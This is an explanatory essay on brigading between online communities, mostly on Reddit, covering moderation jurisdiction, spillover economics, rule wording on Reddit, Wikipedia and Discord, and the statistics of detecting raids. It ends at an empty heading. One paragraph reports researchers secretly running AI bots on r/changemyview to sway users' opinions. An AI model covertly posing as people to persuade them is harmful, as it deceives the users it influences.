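# Brigading and conflict between online communities on platforms with layered moderation

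## What brigading is and why one community's rules cannot stop it

Brigading happens when members of one online community enter another together, usually after someone prompts them, to comment, vote or file reports against it. The members come from the source community and act in the target community. Brigading is a familiar problem on Reddit, where users create and join discussion communities called subreddits, whose names start with "r/".

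*Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web* (Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. A user of r/conspiracy, a subreddit for conspiracy theories, posted a link to a discussion thread in r/Documentaries and invited readers to "Come look at all the brainwashed idiots". The user complained that nobody in the thread would consider that their own country had orchestrated the attacks of 11 September 2001, and added that the smart people who argued otherwise were losing the vote there. A post that links to a post in another community is called a cross-link. Several members of r/conspiracy followed this one and left angry, uncivil comments in r/Documentaries.

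The author never asked anyone to comment or vote. Any user might write "Come look" about any thread, but a reader who shared the author's views could easily work out how to help.

Votes matter as much as comments in brigading. Reddit users can vote content up or down. In an expert statement on the platform, Bernard (2023) explains that the default sorting puts posts with many up votes relative to down votes near the top of their subreddit. The most successful posts also reach r/all, which collects popular content from across the site. Outsiders who vote therefore change what the regulars see, even if they never comment.

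### Two layers of rules

Volunteers called moderators run each subreddit, writing and enforcing its community rules. In a report for the state of California on its terms of service, Reddit (2024) says that they do most of the moderating without the company's involvement. Reddit the company is the central layer. Its sitewide rules, chiefly the Content Policy, apply in every subreddit, and its employees, whom it calls "admins" (short for administrators), enforce them.

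The User Agreement that took effect on 16 September 2024 joins the two layers. Moderators may create and enforce rules for the subreddits they moderate, provided that those rules do not conflict with the agreement itself, the Content Policy or the Moderator Code of Conduct. Reddit also reserves the right to overturn any moderator's decision, while accepting no obligation to do so. (The company has revised the agreement since: ConductAtlas (2026), in its record of the *Reddit User Agreement*, gives 24 March 2026 as the date of a later update.)

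That condition limits a community's rules only where a sitewide rule exists for them to conflict with. If the central layer had no rule against interference, meaning conduct that disrupts another community, a subreddit whose moderators allowed raids would still comply. Reddit has such rules, but moderators' power to govern their own subreddits would not have produced them.

### What brigading is not

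Most traffic between communities is harmless. Kumar and colleagues define a mobilization as a cross-link that brings more comments from source members into the linked thread than would be expected without it. More than nine in ten of the mobilizations they found began with a post that was not hostile. They call the rest negative mobilizations, in which the linking post is hostile to the post it links to, but they warn that not all of the visitors they label "attackers" in these cases write hostile comments. A hostile linking post is therefore decent evidence of a raid but rather poor evidence about any one visitor. Someone who follows a link, reads the thread and disagrees politely is just visiting, and treating every such person as a raider would defeat much of the purpose of links.

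An individual troll is easier to deal with than a brigade. No source community is involved, so the target community's moderators can solve the problem by banning the account, at least until the troll makes another one.

A network of automated accounts can look like a crowd of independent users. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports that University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI bots on r/changemyview, a forum with 3.8 million users, over several months to study how AI can influence opinions. The researchers notified the moderators, who then alerted their users. This was a serious intrusion but not brigading, because no community had mobilized against r/changemyview. One team controlled the bots and could switch them off, whereas the members of r/conspiracy who turned up in r/Documentaries each decided to go.

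Spam also differs from brigading, because the objection is to the material posted rather than to people arriving as a group. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (Leibmann, Weld and colleagues, 2025) classifies the two separately in its study of the rules of 5,225 subreddits between 2018 and 2023. About 75% of communities had a rule on spam or low-quality content, but only 9.2% had one on brigading, defined as "large group actions, including raiding or mass-voting". That definition is somewhat wider than the one used here, because a large group can act together without coming from another community, so the share with a rule about raids between communities is probably lower.

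### Who could have stopped it

It is not obvious that adding the missing rule would have helped in the r/conspiracy case, so the 9.2% figure does not necessarily mean that the other subreddits were negligent.

The moderators of r/conspiracy could have deleted the post, which would have left their members with no link to follow. But the arrangement gave them little reason to. The post suited the subreddit and flattered its regulars, and the angry comments landed on a page that other people had to clean up. Deleting it would have started an argument with their own members and achieved little else. Some moderators would delete such a post anyway, out of decency or to keep good relations with neighbouring communities.

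The moderators of r/Documentaries had reason to act, but they could only delete comments and ban accounts within r/Documentaries, and only after the comments had appeared. They could not remove the post that was sending people over or discipline its author for writing it. Even an explicit r/Documentaries rule against raids would not have applied to an author who wrote only in r/conspiracy and never visited the linked thread. A rule in r/conspiracy would have covered the author, but it would have protected outsiders, and r/conspiracy's moderators had little reason to enforce it.

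The jurisdiction problem is that a call to brigade harms the targeted community, but that community's moderators have no power over the post. The moderators who can remove it run the community where it was posted, which isn't the one affected. On Reddit, only the administrators have authority in both communities.

### Effects that cross a border

Economists know this problem well from studying towns and provinces. They call an effect of one community's conduct on people outside it a spillover. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024), a survey of how levels of government divide their tasks, traces the standard argument to a 1972 work by the economist Wallace Oates. A town deciding how much to spend on its parks weighs the benefits and costs to its own residents. If people from the next town also use the parks, the town doesn't count their benefit,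 so it spends too little. A central government can correct this with a matching grant, which pays part of the town's bill and should pay a larger part when the spillover is larger. When the spillover is harmful, the town does too much of the activity that causes it.

Oates (2001), in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, later set out the harmful case for pollution. Write eᵢ for the emissions in place i and Qᵢ for the quality of the environment there. He distinguishes three situations:

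- Qᵢ = g(eᵢ). Pollution stays where it starts, so each local government can sensibly choose its own standard.
- Qᵢ = f(E), where E is the sum of all emissions. A unit of pollution does the same damage wherever it comes from, as with greenhouse gases, and a central authority has to set the standard.
- Qᵢ = h(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ). Quality in each place depends on who pollutes and where. Oates considers this the most common case in practice, and the most complicated.

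The first formula fits a subreddit's rule about post titles, since hardly anyone outside the subreddit will notice it. Raids belong with the last formula because the harm depends on which community raids which.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a raid brings the source's members 10 units of benefit, in amusement or the satisfaction of having set somebody straight, and does the target's members 30 units of harm, in spoiled threads and wasted evenings. If the source's members vote on the raid, it passes, because they count only their own benefit. A body that answered to both communities would count 10 − 30 = −20 and refuse. The target's members would also refuse, but they have no vote in the source.

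The central layer could also penalize the source for each raid. With a penalty of 30, the source would drop this raid and go ahead only with raids worth more than 30 to it. Any penalty above 10 would stop this raid, but a penalty equal to the damage also gives the right result for the others. Amusement and wasted evenings have no real common unit, but the example requires only that the source ignores the target's loss and that this loss is larger than the source's gain.

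The result is weaker on Reddit because a user can belong to dozens of subreddits, whereas a town's residents mostly live in one town. If people who also vote in the source community bore a third of the target's loss, voters there would be weighing a gain of 10 against a loss of 10, and the vote could go either way. Overlapping membership therefore does some of what Oates wanted a central government to do, though it presumably does least between communities that share few members and think badly of each other.

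Local control can still be better than central control. Agrawal and colleagues describe a 2003 model by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate in which two communities want different amounts of a public good. Central provision works better when spillovers are strong, but when they are weak, the benefit of letting each community choose for itself outweighs the harm from ignoring effects on neighbours. Oates cautions that even for pollution that crosses borders, a uniform national standard will not generally be efficient. A uniform standard seems unlikely to suit subreddits either, since the same twenty hostile visitors might ruin an evening in a support group but entertain a forum for jokes.

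*Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007) further complicates the picture with a model in which stronger spillovers can shrink the advantage of central provision. This happens when communities left to themselves spend more on the public good, so their neighbours benefit more from it. The result seems unlikely to carry over to raids, because raids harm the neighbouring communities.

### Nested enterprises

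The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied why some groups of farmers, herders and fishers had managed shared water and land for generations while others had ruined theirs. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) lists eight features of the arrangements that lasted. The eighth, which she found in the larger and more complex ones, is that people organize the work of governing (making rules, monitoring, enforcing and settling conflicts) in several layers of "nested enterprises".

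Irrigation illustrates her reasoning. Farmers along a small side canal can agree on turns, but how much water reaches their canal depends on a larger group along a bigger canal, and ultimately on the works that divert the river. She argues that rules at one level without rules at the others make an incomplete system that may not endure. In a later chapter in *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009), she describes the job of the larger institutions as governing the interdependencies among the smaller units, and a raid is one such interdependency.

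It is less clear how far to trust the principle. In 1990 Ostrom called her list "quite speculative" and declined to claim that its items were necessary conditions. By the time of the later chapter, her student Michael Cox had coded 33 papers that tested the list, and 24 of them supported it moderately or strongly. That is encouraging, but the tally covers the whole list, so it provides little evidence about nesting in particular. It also provides no direct evidence about websites, because the papers concern forests, pastures, fisheries and irrigation.

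Reddit's two layers also fit Ostrom's list imperfectly. Her seventh principle is that outside authorities do not challenge users' right to devise their own institutions, but Reddit may overturn any moderator's decision at its sole discretion.

### Managing without a centre

Perhaps the communities could settle this between themselves. Oates allows that "Coasian-type negotiations" may sometimes deal with a spillover. The term refers to Ronald Coase, the economist who argued that the parties to such a harm can often bargain their way out of it. With the numbers above, both communities would be better off than after a raid if the target paid the source anything between 10 and 30 to stay home. A payment of 20, for example, would leave each of them 10 better off.

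For this deal to work, somebody has to be able to speak for each community, hold its members to the promise and find something to offer in return. Read literally, the 2024 wording of Reddit's User Agreement forbids the deal. Moderators may not make agreements with third parties on behalf of their subreddits without Reddit's written approval, and they may not perform moderation actions in return for compensation or favours from third parties. A worse problem is that a community that can get 20 for not raiding has a good reason to threaten raids.

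The communities might pay each other in restraint instead. Suppose each can raid the other, with the same gain of 10 and the same loss of 30. If both raid, each ends the round at −20, and if neither does, each ends at 0. A community that breaks the truce gains 10 once, and then loses 20 in every later round if the other side retaliates for good. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a community gives to the next round relative to the present one. Keeping the truce pays when

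10 ≤ 20δ / (1 − δ),

which means when δ is at least one third. That is not much patience to ask for. But the sum assumes that both sides can do equal damage, that they expect to keep meeting, and that each can tell whose members attacked and can hold back its own. On a subreddit anyone with an account and a grievance can post a link. And the threat that keeps this peace is more brigading.

Economists have built models in which no central authority is needed. In a 1993 model by Dietmar Wellisch, communities voluntarily pay one another because each takes account of the people who would otherwise move in or out. Agrawal and colleagues cite this model but regard such results as "idiosyncratic exceptions" to the general view.

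A field case in Ostrom's book supports the counter-view more strongly. On the Bacarra-Vintar river in the northern Philippines, nine irrigation societies maintain a 100-metre dam of bamboo, leaves, sand and rock, which the river destroys every rainy season. Two of the societies began working together voluntarily, a third joined under a written agreement in 1906, and the others followed over the next few decades. The heads of the nine societies form the board that decides when to rebuild, but each society controls its own finances and internal affairs. In 1980, members owed an average of about 39 days of unpaid labour and turned up for about 94% of them.

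These farmers built a second layer, which is consistent with Ostrom's view of nesting, but the case shows that nobody above them had to impose it. But they had advantages that quarrelling subreddits lack. None of the societies wanted the dam to fail, each work team could watch the others, and some societies had by-laws that let them expel a member and confiscate the member's land. r/conspiracy and r/Documentaries don't depend on a shared resource like the dam, and a banned user can open a new account.

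The remaining option is for the targeted community to separate itself from the raiders. It could admit only people it has approved, but it would need a way to tell raiders from newcomers and would have to accept losing newcomers who won't wait. Communities that run their own servers can also cut the connection to a hostile community entirely. Subreddits can't do this while they stay on Reddit, because the company controls the accounts, the voting system and r/all.

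## Writing a rule against interference

It makes sense for a platform's central administrators to write the rule against interference, because a sitewide rule can cover both the post that sends people over and the thread where they arrive. The rule's scope is harder to settle. An administrator handling a complaint has to know whether votes count as well as comments, whether anyone must have meant harm, whether posting a link is enough to break the rule, and whether to act against the post's author, the visitors or the moderators who left the post up.

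Specific cases help to test any proposed wording. Suppose some members of a cycling subreddit dislike a thread in a subreddit for drivers. One of them posts a link to it and explains why the thread's advice about overtaking is dangerous. Another posts a screenshot of the thread without a link. A third posts the link with the words "go and vote this down".

The remaining case is a real community, r/ShitRedditSays, which Morris described in *Is Reddit being gamed by a 4,500-strong downvote brigade?* as a subreddit for highlighting and mocking bigoted comments from elsewhere on the site. He thought this was hardly a bad idea, but worried it could also encourage members to vote those comments down.

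Most people presumably want a rule that permits the argument about overtaking and forbids the call for votes. The screenshot and r/ShitRedditSays are more contentious.

### Votes, comments, reports and messages

Moderators can do little about votes. *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019) reports that a moderator of r/unpopularopinion, a subreddit for views that most people reject, said the team could not police voting because it could not see it. A community can still ask its members not to vote elsewhere. According to *Crawling the Downvote Brigades of Reddit* (2013), r/SRSSucks, a subreddit opposed to r/ShitRedditSays, told its members not to join downvote brigades and warned that it might ban anyone it caught. Its moderators probably could not have caught members who didn't reveal that they had taken part.

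Leaving votes out of the rule would be a mistake, though. *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024), an interview study of people who discuss guns on Reddit, found that participants were afraid to post in subreddits with opposing views. Some were also afraid to post among people who agreed with them, because they suspected outsiders of mass downvoting there. Like moderators, they couldn't see where the votes came from. The study proposes showing this information, which would also help moderators judge whether a brigade was under way. Until Reddit does something like that, only the company can enforce a rule about voting.

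The rule should cover upvotes as well as downvotes. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) defines vote brigading as a large group conspiring to vote a post or idea up or down, and gives the older site Digg as an example of upvoting. Only users with many friends could hope to reach Digg's front page, because their friends' early votes made a post visible to everyone else. Visitors from a source community can likewise upvote a hostile comment in the target community's thread to make it more visible.

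Interference through comments is easier to write a rule against than interference through reports, because everyone can see comments. A crowd can report a target's posts in bulk to try to get them removed, but sincere users also send in many reports that lead nowhere. Reddit's filing to California for the third quarter of 2023 lists 978,928 items that ordinary users reported as possible harassment and 80,786 user-reported items that Reddit removed for harassment, or roughly 8%, though the two counts cover slightly different sets of items. Most of the other reports were probably honest disagreements about what harassment is, so a rule against abusive reporting needs some test of bad faith.

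The chat platform Discord prohibits false, misleading or abusive reports to the company in its *Community Guidelines* (2025). A report counts as false or misleading only if it contains demonstrably untrue information and the sender intends to manipulate Discord's staff. If a crowd searched for real but trivial violations and reported them, its reports would not be false or misleading under this rule, although Discord might still call them abusive.

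Rule-writers can give less attention to private messages, at least on Reddit, because the company's definition of harassment already covers messages and chat as well as public posts.

### From etiquette to a sitewide rule

Reddit first treated brigading largely as a matter of etiquette. Morris wrote that downvote brigades were against the site's etiquette standards and called them a kind of cheat. In 2015, when the etiquette page was still in use, users argued about whether brigading broke any actual rule. Some pointed out that the list of rules did not mention it, and others replied that it fell under the rules against manipulating votes and breaking the site. That reply is convincing for mass voting but much less so for a crowd that only leaves comments.

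Users also had a technical convention, the "no participation" link. Someone linking to another subreddit replaced "www" with "np" at the start of the address, and readers who did not subscribe to that subreddit were supposed to see a read-only page. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* reports that Reddit encouraged the practice. In its example, a Yankees fan who followed such a link from r/yankees to r/redsox, the subreddit of a rival baseball team, would be unable to vote down posts that favoured the Red Sox.

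People posting links could ignore the convention, and those who wanted a raid had no reason to follow it. The read-only page came from the target subreddit's style sheet, which hid the voting and commenting buttons, so the link did nothing if the target's moderators had not set this up. Readers could restore the buttons by changing "np" to "www" in the address. Some subreddits required these links (Leibmann and colleagues include "Use NP Links" among community rules on brigading), while others banned them.

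Such a rule may still have pleased the community that adopted it. Leibmann and colleagues found that people's opinion of how their community is governed improves immediately after moderators add a rule, though the effect diminishes after six months. That finding covers rules in general and only the community that adds them, and the target's members might have noticed no difference.

By 2018 Reddit also had guidelines for moderators, which the Moderator Code of Conduct later replaced. The bigger change for ordinary users came in 2020, when the company rewrote its sitewide rules. In the introduction to its *Content Policy*, Reddit says that "no community should be used as a weapon" and asks users to follow the rules of the communities they take part in and not to interfere with those they don't belong to.

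Rule 2 of the policy turns the request into a prohibition. Users should post authentic content in communities where they have a personal interest. They must not cheat, manipulate content (including by spamming or manipulating votes) "or otherwise interfere with or disrupt Reddit communities".

The word "otherwise" greatly widens the rule to cover floods of comments and reports, which the named examples leave out. Rule 2 also drops the introduction's restriction to communities the user does not belong to. That is sensible, because a raider could get around the restriction by joining the target community with one click.

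But Rule 2 doesn't answer most of the rule-writer's questions. It has no test of intent or coordination and does not mention links. The word "brigading" doesn't appear in the policy, though Reddit has relied on the idea in serious cases. Reason's *Reddit's Messy Fight Over COVID Misinformation* reports that the company cited brigading as its reason for banning r/NoNewNormal, a subreddit opposed to COVID restrictions, after 80 brigades in about a month.

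The separate rule against harassment fills part of the gap. Reddit defines harassment as anything that works to shut someone out of the conversation through intimidation or abuse. Encouraging others to menace people, abuse them or follow them around the site counts, but downvoting and strong disagreement do not. The cyclist who writes "go and vote this down" is therefore not encouraging harassment, and an administrator would have to treat the post as vote manipulation under Rule 2. If the cyclist had written "go and tell them what you think of them", the classification would depend on whether "tell them" meant argument or abuse.

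### Purpose, coordination or effect

A rule against interference can require proof of intent to harm, of coordination, or only of harm. Discord's rule on raids requires both intent and coordination. It prohibits "coordinating server joins for the purpose of harassing server members", as did an earlier version of the guidelines. If a popular streamer mentions a server and 5,000 people join that evening with no intent to harass, nobody has broken the rule, even if the moderators are overwhelmed.

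The wording is also narrower than the everyday meaning of "raid". Discord's advice to people who run servers describes a raid as many users or bots joining at once with disruptive or malicious intent. Two hundred people who join a server to paste song lyrics are disrupting it, but it is debatable whether they are harassing its members.

A rule that names server joins also leaves out raids on other sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization, found that far-right groups on Discord were plotting raids on sites such as Twitch, according to Engadget's *Discord's new policies ban dangerous health misinformation*. Discord can still act on these raids under its general ban on coordinating harassment, which lists server raiding as only one example. It also reserves the right to consider behaviour outside its platform.

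Proving purpose is easy when the organizers write their plan down. It is much harder with the r/conspiracy post that invited readers to "Come look" at a thread, because its author could say he only wanted people to look.

A test of effect avoids this problem. Reddit's definition of harassment partly works this way, since it covers behaviour that would discourage a reasonable person from participating on the site. An administrator can apply that definition to hostile comments without having to determine what the commenters intended. But applying a test of effect to the person who posted the link makes them answer for what strangers did, and the same words could be acceptable or a violation depending on how many people saw them.

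Wikipedia mixes the approaches. Its volunteer editors settle disputes, such as whether to delete an article, through open discussions, which a few dozen new arrivals can swamp. Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy is mainly about sockpuppets, extra accounts that one person uses to deceive others. But it also prohibits recruiting people, on the site or elsewhere, to create accounts or edit anonymously in order to influence a decision. Wikipedians call these recruits "meatpuppets". Recruiting them breaks the rule only if the recruiter has that purpose.

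The policy requires less proof about the recruits. New users who behave just like an existing party to a dispute, and who appear to be there only for that purpose, may face the same remedies as the person they are supporting. A 2005 decision by Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, its highest panel for disputes between editors, went further by allowing editors to treat a party as one person when it is unclear whether it is one person with several accounts or several people with similar habits.

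This would be alarming if it usually led to expulsion, but the consequence is often much milder. Editors may give the newcomers' opinions less weight, or attach a note that they have made few or no other edits. An honest newcomer loses some influence this way but can stay and earn more. It seems right to accept weaker evidence for responses this mild and to require stronger evidence before suspending anyone.

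### Whether a link is enough

Since most links between communities do no harm, a rule that treated every link as interference would mostly catch innocent people.

Wikipedia has a more precise answer in its guideline on canvassing, meaning notifying other editors of a discussion in order to sway its outcome. The guideline accepts that editors will tell one another about discussions and regulates how they do it. It looks at four things:

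- how many people the editor notifies
- whether the message is neutral
- whether the editor chose the audience for its opinions
- whether the editor notified people openly

Suppose someone proposes deleting an article about a disused railway station. An editor may post a neutral notice on the discussion page for people who write about railways. But if she writes privately to fifteen editors who always vote to keep such articles, she is canvassing, even if her message is polite.

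Willison (2008), a blogger and programmer, objected that the policy seemed designed to discourage subject experts in favour of "Wikipedia process gnomes", the regulars who know the procedures. He has a point, because the people who know the most about a disused station may not have Wikipedia accounts, and recruiting them from outside comes close to what the sockpuppetry policy prohibits. The guideline's defenders can reply that a neutral notice in an open place would still reach many of the experts. The objection is stronger where votes are simply counted, since campaigning is a normal part of elections.

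The four features do not transfer well to Reddit. The post about overtaking would fail on neutrality because it is openly critical, and on audience because it addresses a subreddit full of cyclists, yet a rule on Reddit ought to allow posts like it. Wikipedia can demand a neutral notice because the editor can make her argument in the discussion itself, where it belongs. On Reddit, the linking post usually starts a separate conversation, and the criticism is the reason for having it.

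The attention to the request does transfer. Readers told to "go and vote this down" are being asked to act in the other thread, whereas readers of the post about overtaking are being asked to agree with an argument, which they can do without leaving the cycling subreddit.

### A duty on users or on moderators

A rule addressed to users has to be enforced against many people who each did very little. If three hundred visitors each cast one vote, they may ruin the thread, but no single vote looks worth an administrator's time. The source community has few moderators by comparison, and a duty imposed by the platform gives them a reason they otherwise lack to delete the post that sent the visitors.

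Reddit's rule against interference is Rule 3 of its Moderator Code of Conduct, "Respect Your Neighbors". Under the User Agreement, anyone who moderates a subreddit agrees to follow the Code. Moderators also agree to take appropriate action on the reports they receive, which may mean removing the content, promptly referring the matter to Reddit, or both.

Reddit does use the Code against interference. The ADL, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, took up the case of a group of moderators who were struggling with antisemitism in their communities. The ADL says the steps Reddit took after they talked included starting proceedings under the Code over interference with some Jewish communities.

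A duty on moderators can easily ask too much of volunteers. They cannot see their members' votes and have no say over what those members do in another subreddit. They can see the linking post and the comments under it, including any that boast about having voted or urge others to go over. It seems fair to hold them to that much. (Showing that moderators encouraged an attack, as opposed to missing it, is a separate problem of evidence.)

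### How the rules treat the four cases

None of the three platforms has published a ruling on these exact cases, but their rules would probably apply as follows. The Wikipedia column assumes that the linked page is a discussion where editors are making a decision.

| Case | Reddit | Wikipedia | Discord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical post with a link | Allowed, unless an administrator stretches "interfere" | Canvassing, because neither the message nor the audience is neutral | Allowed |
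| Screenshot without a link | Allowed | Canvassing if it is meant to bring people to the discussion | Allowed |
| "Go and vote this down" | Prohibited as vote manipulation | Prohibited | Outside the raid clause, which concerns joining a server to harass its members |
| Community documenting hate | Depends on what its members do afterwards | Prohibited if it recruits people to influence decisions | Allowed unless it coordinates harassment |

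Screenshots limit what any rule about links can achieve, because a reader can search for the thread's title and find it in half a minute. The extra effort will put off some casual visitors, which is a real benefit, but it won't stop determined ones. Screenshots also make honest discussion harder, because readers of a cropped image can't easily check what the other side wrote. A ban on links would therefore push fair critics toward a worse form of evidence while only slowing down the raiders.

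r/ShitRedditSays is harder still. According to *Crawling the Downvote Brigades of Reddit*, many users considered it a downvote brigade regardless of what the subreddit itself had to say on the matter. The author set out to check by writing a program that recorded the score of each comment when r/ShitRedditSays linked to it and returned later to see how the score had changed. A falling score would be suggestive but would not settle the argument, because a bigoted comment can lose votes among its own readers too.

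There is a good case for allowing communities that point out hate elsewhere on a platform. People who want the platform to deal with hate have to show where it is, and a rule that stopped them would mainly protect the people who post it. But a subreddit that gives its members something new to be angry about every day can prompt brigading without asking for votes. Discord strongly discourages vigilantism for related reasons, warning that people who take enforcement into their own hands can endanger others and interfere with investigations.

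An administrator could reasonably allow the collection but regulate how its moderators run it, for example by requiring them to make members hide usernames and to remove comments that boast of voting in the linked thread. This would preserve the record of what people wrote while making it harder to target them.

### Criticism and mobilization

The main objection to broad rules is that they suppress criticism between communities. Moderators cannot know in advance what "otherwise interfere" includes, so cautious ones will delete anything that might annoy another community. That community can also abuse the rule by reporting its critics for interference whenever they link to it. Unpopular communities are most at risk because they cannot expect the benefit of the doubt.

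*The View from the Other Side* (2017), a study of r/KotakuInAction, provides some evidence of this fear. The subreddit is for supporters of GamerGate, an online campaign about video games and games journalism that many people associate with harassment. At the time, Reddit prohibited content that threatened, harassed or bullied people, or encouraged others to do so. Some participants in the study believed that the moderators worried most about a ban under this policy, and one thought that the administrators were "probably always looking for good reasons to ban us".

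This is decent evidence that a sitewide rule can worry a community, but weaker evidence that it suppresses legitimate criticism. A community that borders on harassment ought to be somewhat nervous about a rule against it, and its moderators may have removed only the posts the rule was meant to stop. Proper support for the objection would include examples of fair criticism that moderators deleted out of caution.

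Defenders of broad rules reply that people get around narrow ones by implication. If the rule prohibits only explicit requests for votes, users will learn to leave out the request, as in the r/conspiracy post. A list of forbidden phrases wouldn't solve this, because users would keep finding new ones.

Both companies have kept some room to deal with this. Reddit asks users to follow the spirit of its rules as well as the letter, and Discord reserves the right to act against conduct that violates the spirit of its guidelines when they do not explicitly cover a harm. These clauses help against evasion, but they bring back the uncertainty that worried the participants from r/KotakuInAction.

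The worry about suppressed criticism is strongest when critics could be punished under the rule, but people worried about evasion mostly want the raid to stop, which doesn't require punishing the critic. The rule could therefore prohibit users only from making explicit calls to vote, harass or report in bad faith, and from taking part in the resulting raid. It could give moderators a broader duty to act once they learn that a post is causing a raid on another community, however innocent its wording.

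The moderators of the cycling subreddit could act without deleting the criticism. They could leave up the argument about overtaking and ask the author to replace the link with a copy of the relevant passage. This would be slightly less convenient for critics, and some raiders would still find the thread. It would also work only if somebody noticed the raid on the drivers' subreddit in time and worked out which post the visitors came from.

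## Detecting an attack in activity records

A moderator who suspects a raid usually has little evidence beyond a thread full of unfamiliar names, which may belong to raiders, newcomers, or regular readers who have never commented before. To tell them apart, the moderator would need to know where else each account has been active. Researchers have looked for raids across all of Reddit using public archives that record who wrote each comment, where and when. The archives don't record who voted on each comment.

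### Counting the visitors who follow a link

Kumar and colleagues searched 40 months of these records, from January 2014 to April 2017. Reddit doesn't mark raids, so they started from cross-links. They collected 137,113 cross-links among 36,000 communities and checked whether each had brought members of the source community into the linked thread.

A user counted as a source member if they had commented in the source community, but not in the target community, during the 30 days before the day of the link. Target members had commented in the target community but not in the source community over the same period. Excluding people who had commented in both makes the two groups easy to separate, but it drops those most likely to have a history with both sides.

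A popular thread attracts strangers even if nobody links to it, so they also needed to estimate what would have happened without the link. They matched each linked thread with the post closest to it in time that was from the same community and had no cross-links. They kept only pairs that had nearly the same number of comments when the link appeared. Then they counted the comments by source members in both threads during the 12 hours before the link and the 12 hours after it.

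Comments by source members increased 1.6-fold on average in the matched threads and 8.8-fold in the linked threads. Kumar and colleagues therefore counted a cross-link as a mobilization if these comments increased more than 1.6-fold in the linked thread. By this rule, 22,075 of the cross-links, about 16%, were mobilizations.

Suppose the cyclist posts the link to the drivers' thread about overtaking at noon. Members of the cycling subreddit left 3 comments in that thread between midnight and noon, and 12 between noon and midnight. The ratio is 12 / 3 = 4, so this is a mobilization under the rule. At the baseline rate, they would have left 3 × 1.6 = 4.8 comments in the afternoon and evening, so the link probably brought about seven extra.

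Now suppose there was 1 comment before noon and 2 after. The ratio is 2, which also passes, although the excess over the baseline is less than half a comment. The paper sets no minimum number of comments. If comments arrive independently at random and 1.6 are expected, then even without a link, two or more will appear about 48% of the time. Nine or more, roughly the average increase in the linked threads, would appear less than once in 10,000 trials. The 8.8-fold average is therefore strong evidence that links send people over, although passing the test is weak evidence about a thread with only a handful of comments.

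Low counts are probably common because of how the study defines members. Read literally, the definition of a source member excludes anyone who commented in the target community during the previous 30 days, so the only earlier comments that count are those from the day of the link. That leaves 12 hours of comments for a link posted at noon but only one hour for a link posted at 1 a.m.

Kumar and colleagues do not report how many of the matched threads also pass the test. If 2% did, most of the 22,075 mobilizations would be real, but if 10% did, more than half could be due to chance. Requiring at least five comments after the link would reduce the probability of passing by chance from 48% in the one-comment example to about 2%. However, it could miss attacks on small communities, where four hostile visitors can be a serious problem.

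### Deciding which links are hostile

Since most mobilizations are harmless, the next step is to find the hostile ones. Kumar and colleagues paid online workers to read 1,020 randomly chosen pairs of posts and judge the linking post's attitude to the linked one. Two workers judged each pair and nearly always agreed. Very few posts were positive, so the researchers merged positive with neutral. They then trained a classifier on text features such as emotional vocabulary, readability and punctuation. Its accuracy was 0.80, and it labelled 8% of the remaining linking posts hostile. Using these labels, they identified 1,809 hostile mobilizations.

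An accuracy of 80% sounds respectable, but if 8% of posts are hostile, a program that called every post neutral would be right 92% of the time. Suppose the 80% holds for a batch of 1,000 linking posts, of which the classifier labels 80 hostile. It makes 200 mistakes:

- If all 80 of its hostile labels are right, the 200 mistakes are all hostile posts that it called neutral. There are then 280 hostile posts, and it found 29% of them.
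- If all 80 labels are wrong, the other 120 mistakes are hostile posts that it called neutral, and it found none of the hostile posts.

Either way, the classifier misses most of the hostile posts. This calculation assumes that the classifier is as accurate on the remaining posts as on the labelled sample. The paper does not report the mix of labels in that sample or separate rates for false positives and false negatives. Even so, 80% accuracy is hard to reconcile with a hostile class of only 8% of posts unless many posts were mislabelled.

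The classifier's mistakes are probably not random. Random mistakes would make negative and neutral mobilizations look more alike than they really are, but a classifier that relies heavily on vocabulary should do better with "brainwashed idiots" than with sarcasm. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they capture only explicit hostility, and that communities with rules against derogatory posts may express it indirectly.

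### Using the prediction as an alarm

Counting comments for 12 hours after a link is too slow for a moderator who wants to prevent a raid. Kumar and colleagues therefore also tried to predict, as soon as someone posts a cross-link, whether it will mobilize anyone.

The main model is a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time. The sequence starts with a list of numbers representing the author, followed by one list each for the source and target communities, and then up to 50 words of the post. Training gives two communities similar numbers if similar people post in them. Such models are usually scored by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random cross-link that mobilized people above a random one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5. A network that read only the text scored 0.66, adding the author and communities raised this to 0.72, and combining the network with 263 hand-made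 features raised it to 0.76.

The test probably overstates how well the model would work in practice. The researchers divided the cross-links at random instead of training on earlier ones and testing on later ones. They also used all 40 months of posts to produce the numbers for users and communities, so for many of the test links, those numbers contain later information that a working alarm would not have.

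Even so, suppose it catches 70% of the cross-links that mobilize people and gives a false alarm for 30% of the rest. This operating point is illustrative, since the paper doesn't publish one, though it is roughly what an AUC of 0.76 allows. With 16% of cross-links mobilizing people, 1,000 of them would divide as follows:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilizes people | 112 | 48 | 160 |
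| Does not | 252 | 588 | 840 |
| Total | 364 | 636 | 1,000 |

About 31% of the alarms (112 of 364) would be correct. Most would be false, even though the model is much better than guessing, because cross-links that mobilize nobody are far more common than those that mobilize someone.

The share of correct alarms is much lower if the moderator cares only about hostile visits. The model predicts mobilizations of every kind, and only about 9 of the 112 it correctly predicts would be negative, or 2.5% of all alarms. Kumar and colleagues suggest combining the model with their sentiment classifier. If hostile wording is as common among the false alarms as among the correct ones, that would leave about 29 alarms per thousand links, 9 of them correct. The share would again be 31%, although "correct" would now mean whatever the sentiment classifier labels hostile.

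Whether 31% is good enough depends on what follows an alarm. The study's cross-links averaged about 113 a day across the whole site, so the combined system would have raised three or four alarms a day, and a small team of administrators could have read every flagged post. Today's numbers would be different, and the study's count excludes overlapping links. The system would be a poor basis for locking threads automatically, because about two out of three locks would be mistakes. Stanford's network analysis project, SNAP, has published the code and data for the predictions, so others could test how well the model predicts future attacks.

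### Inferring conflict from votes

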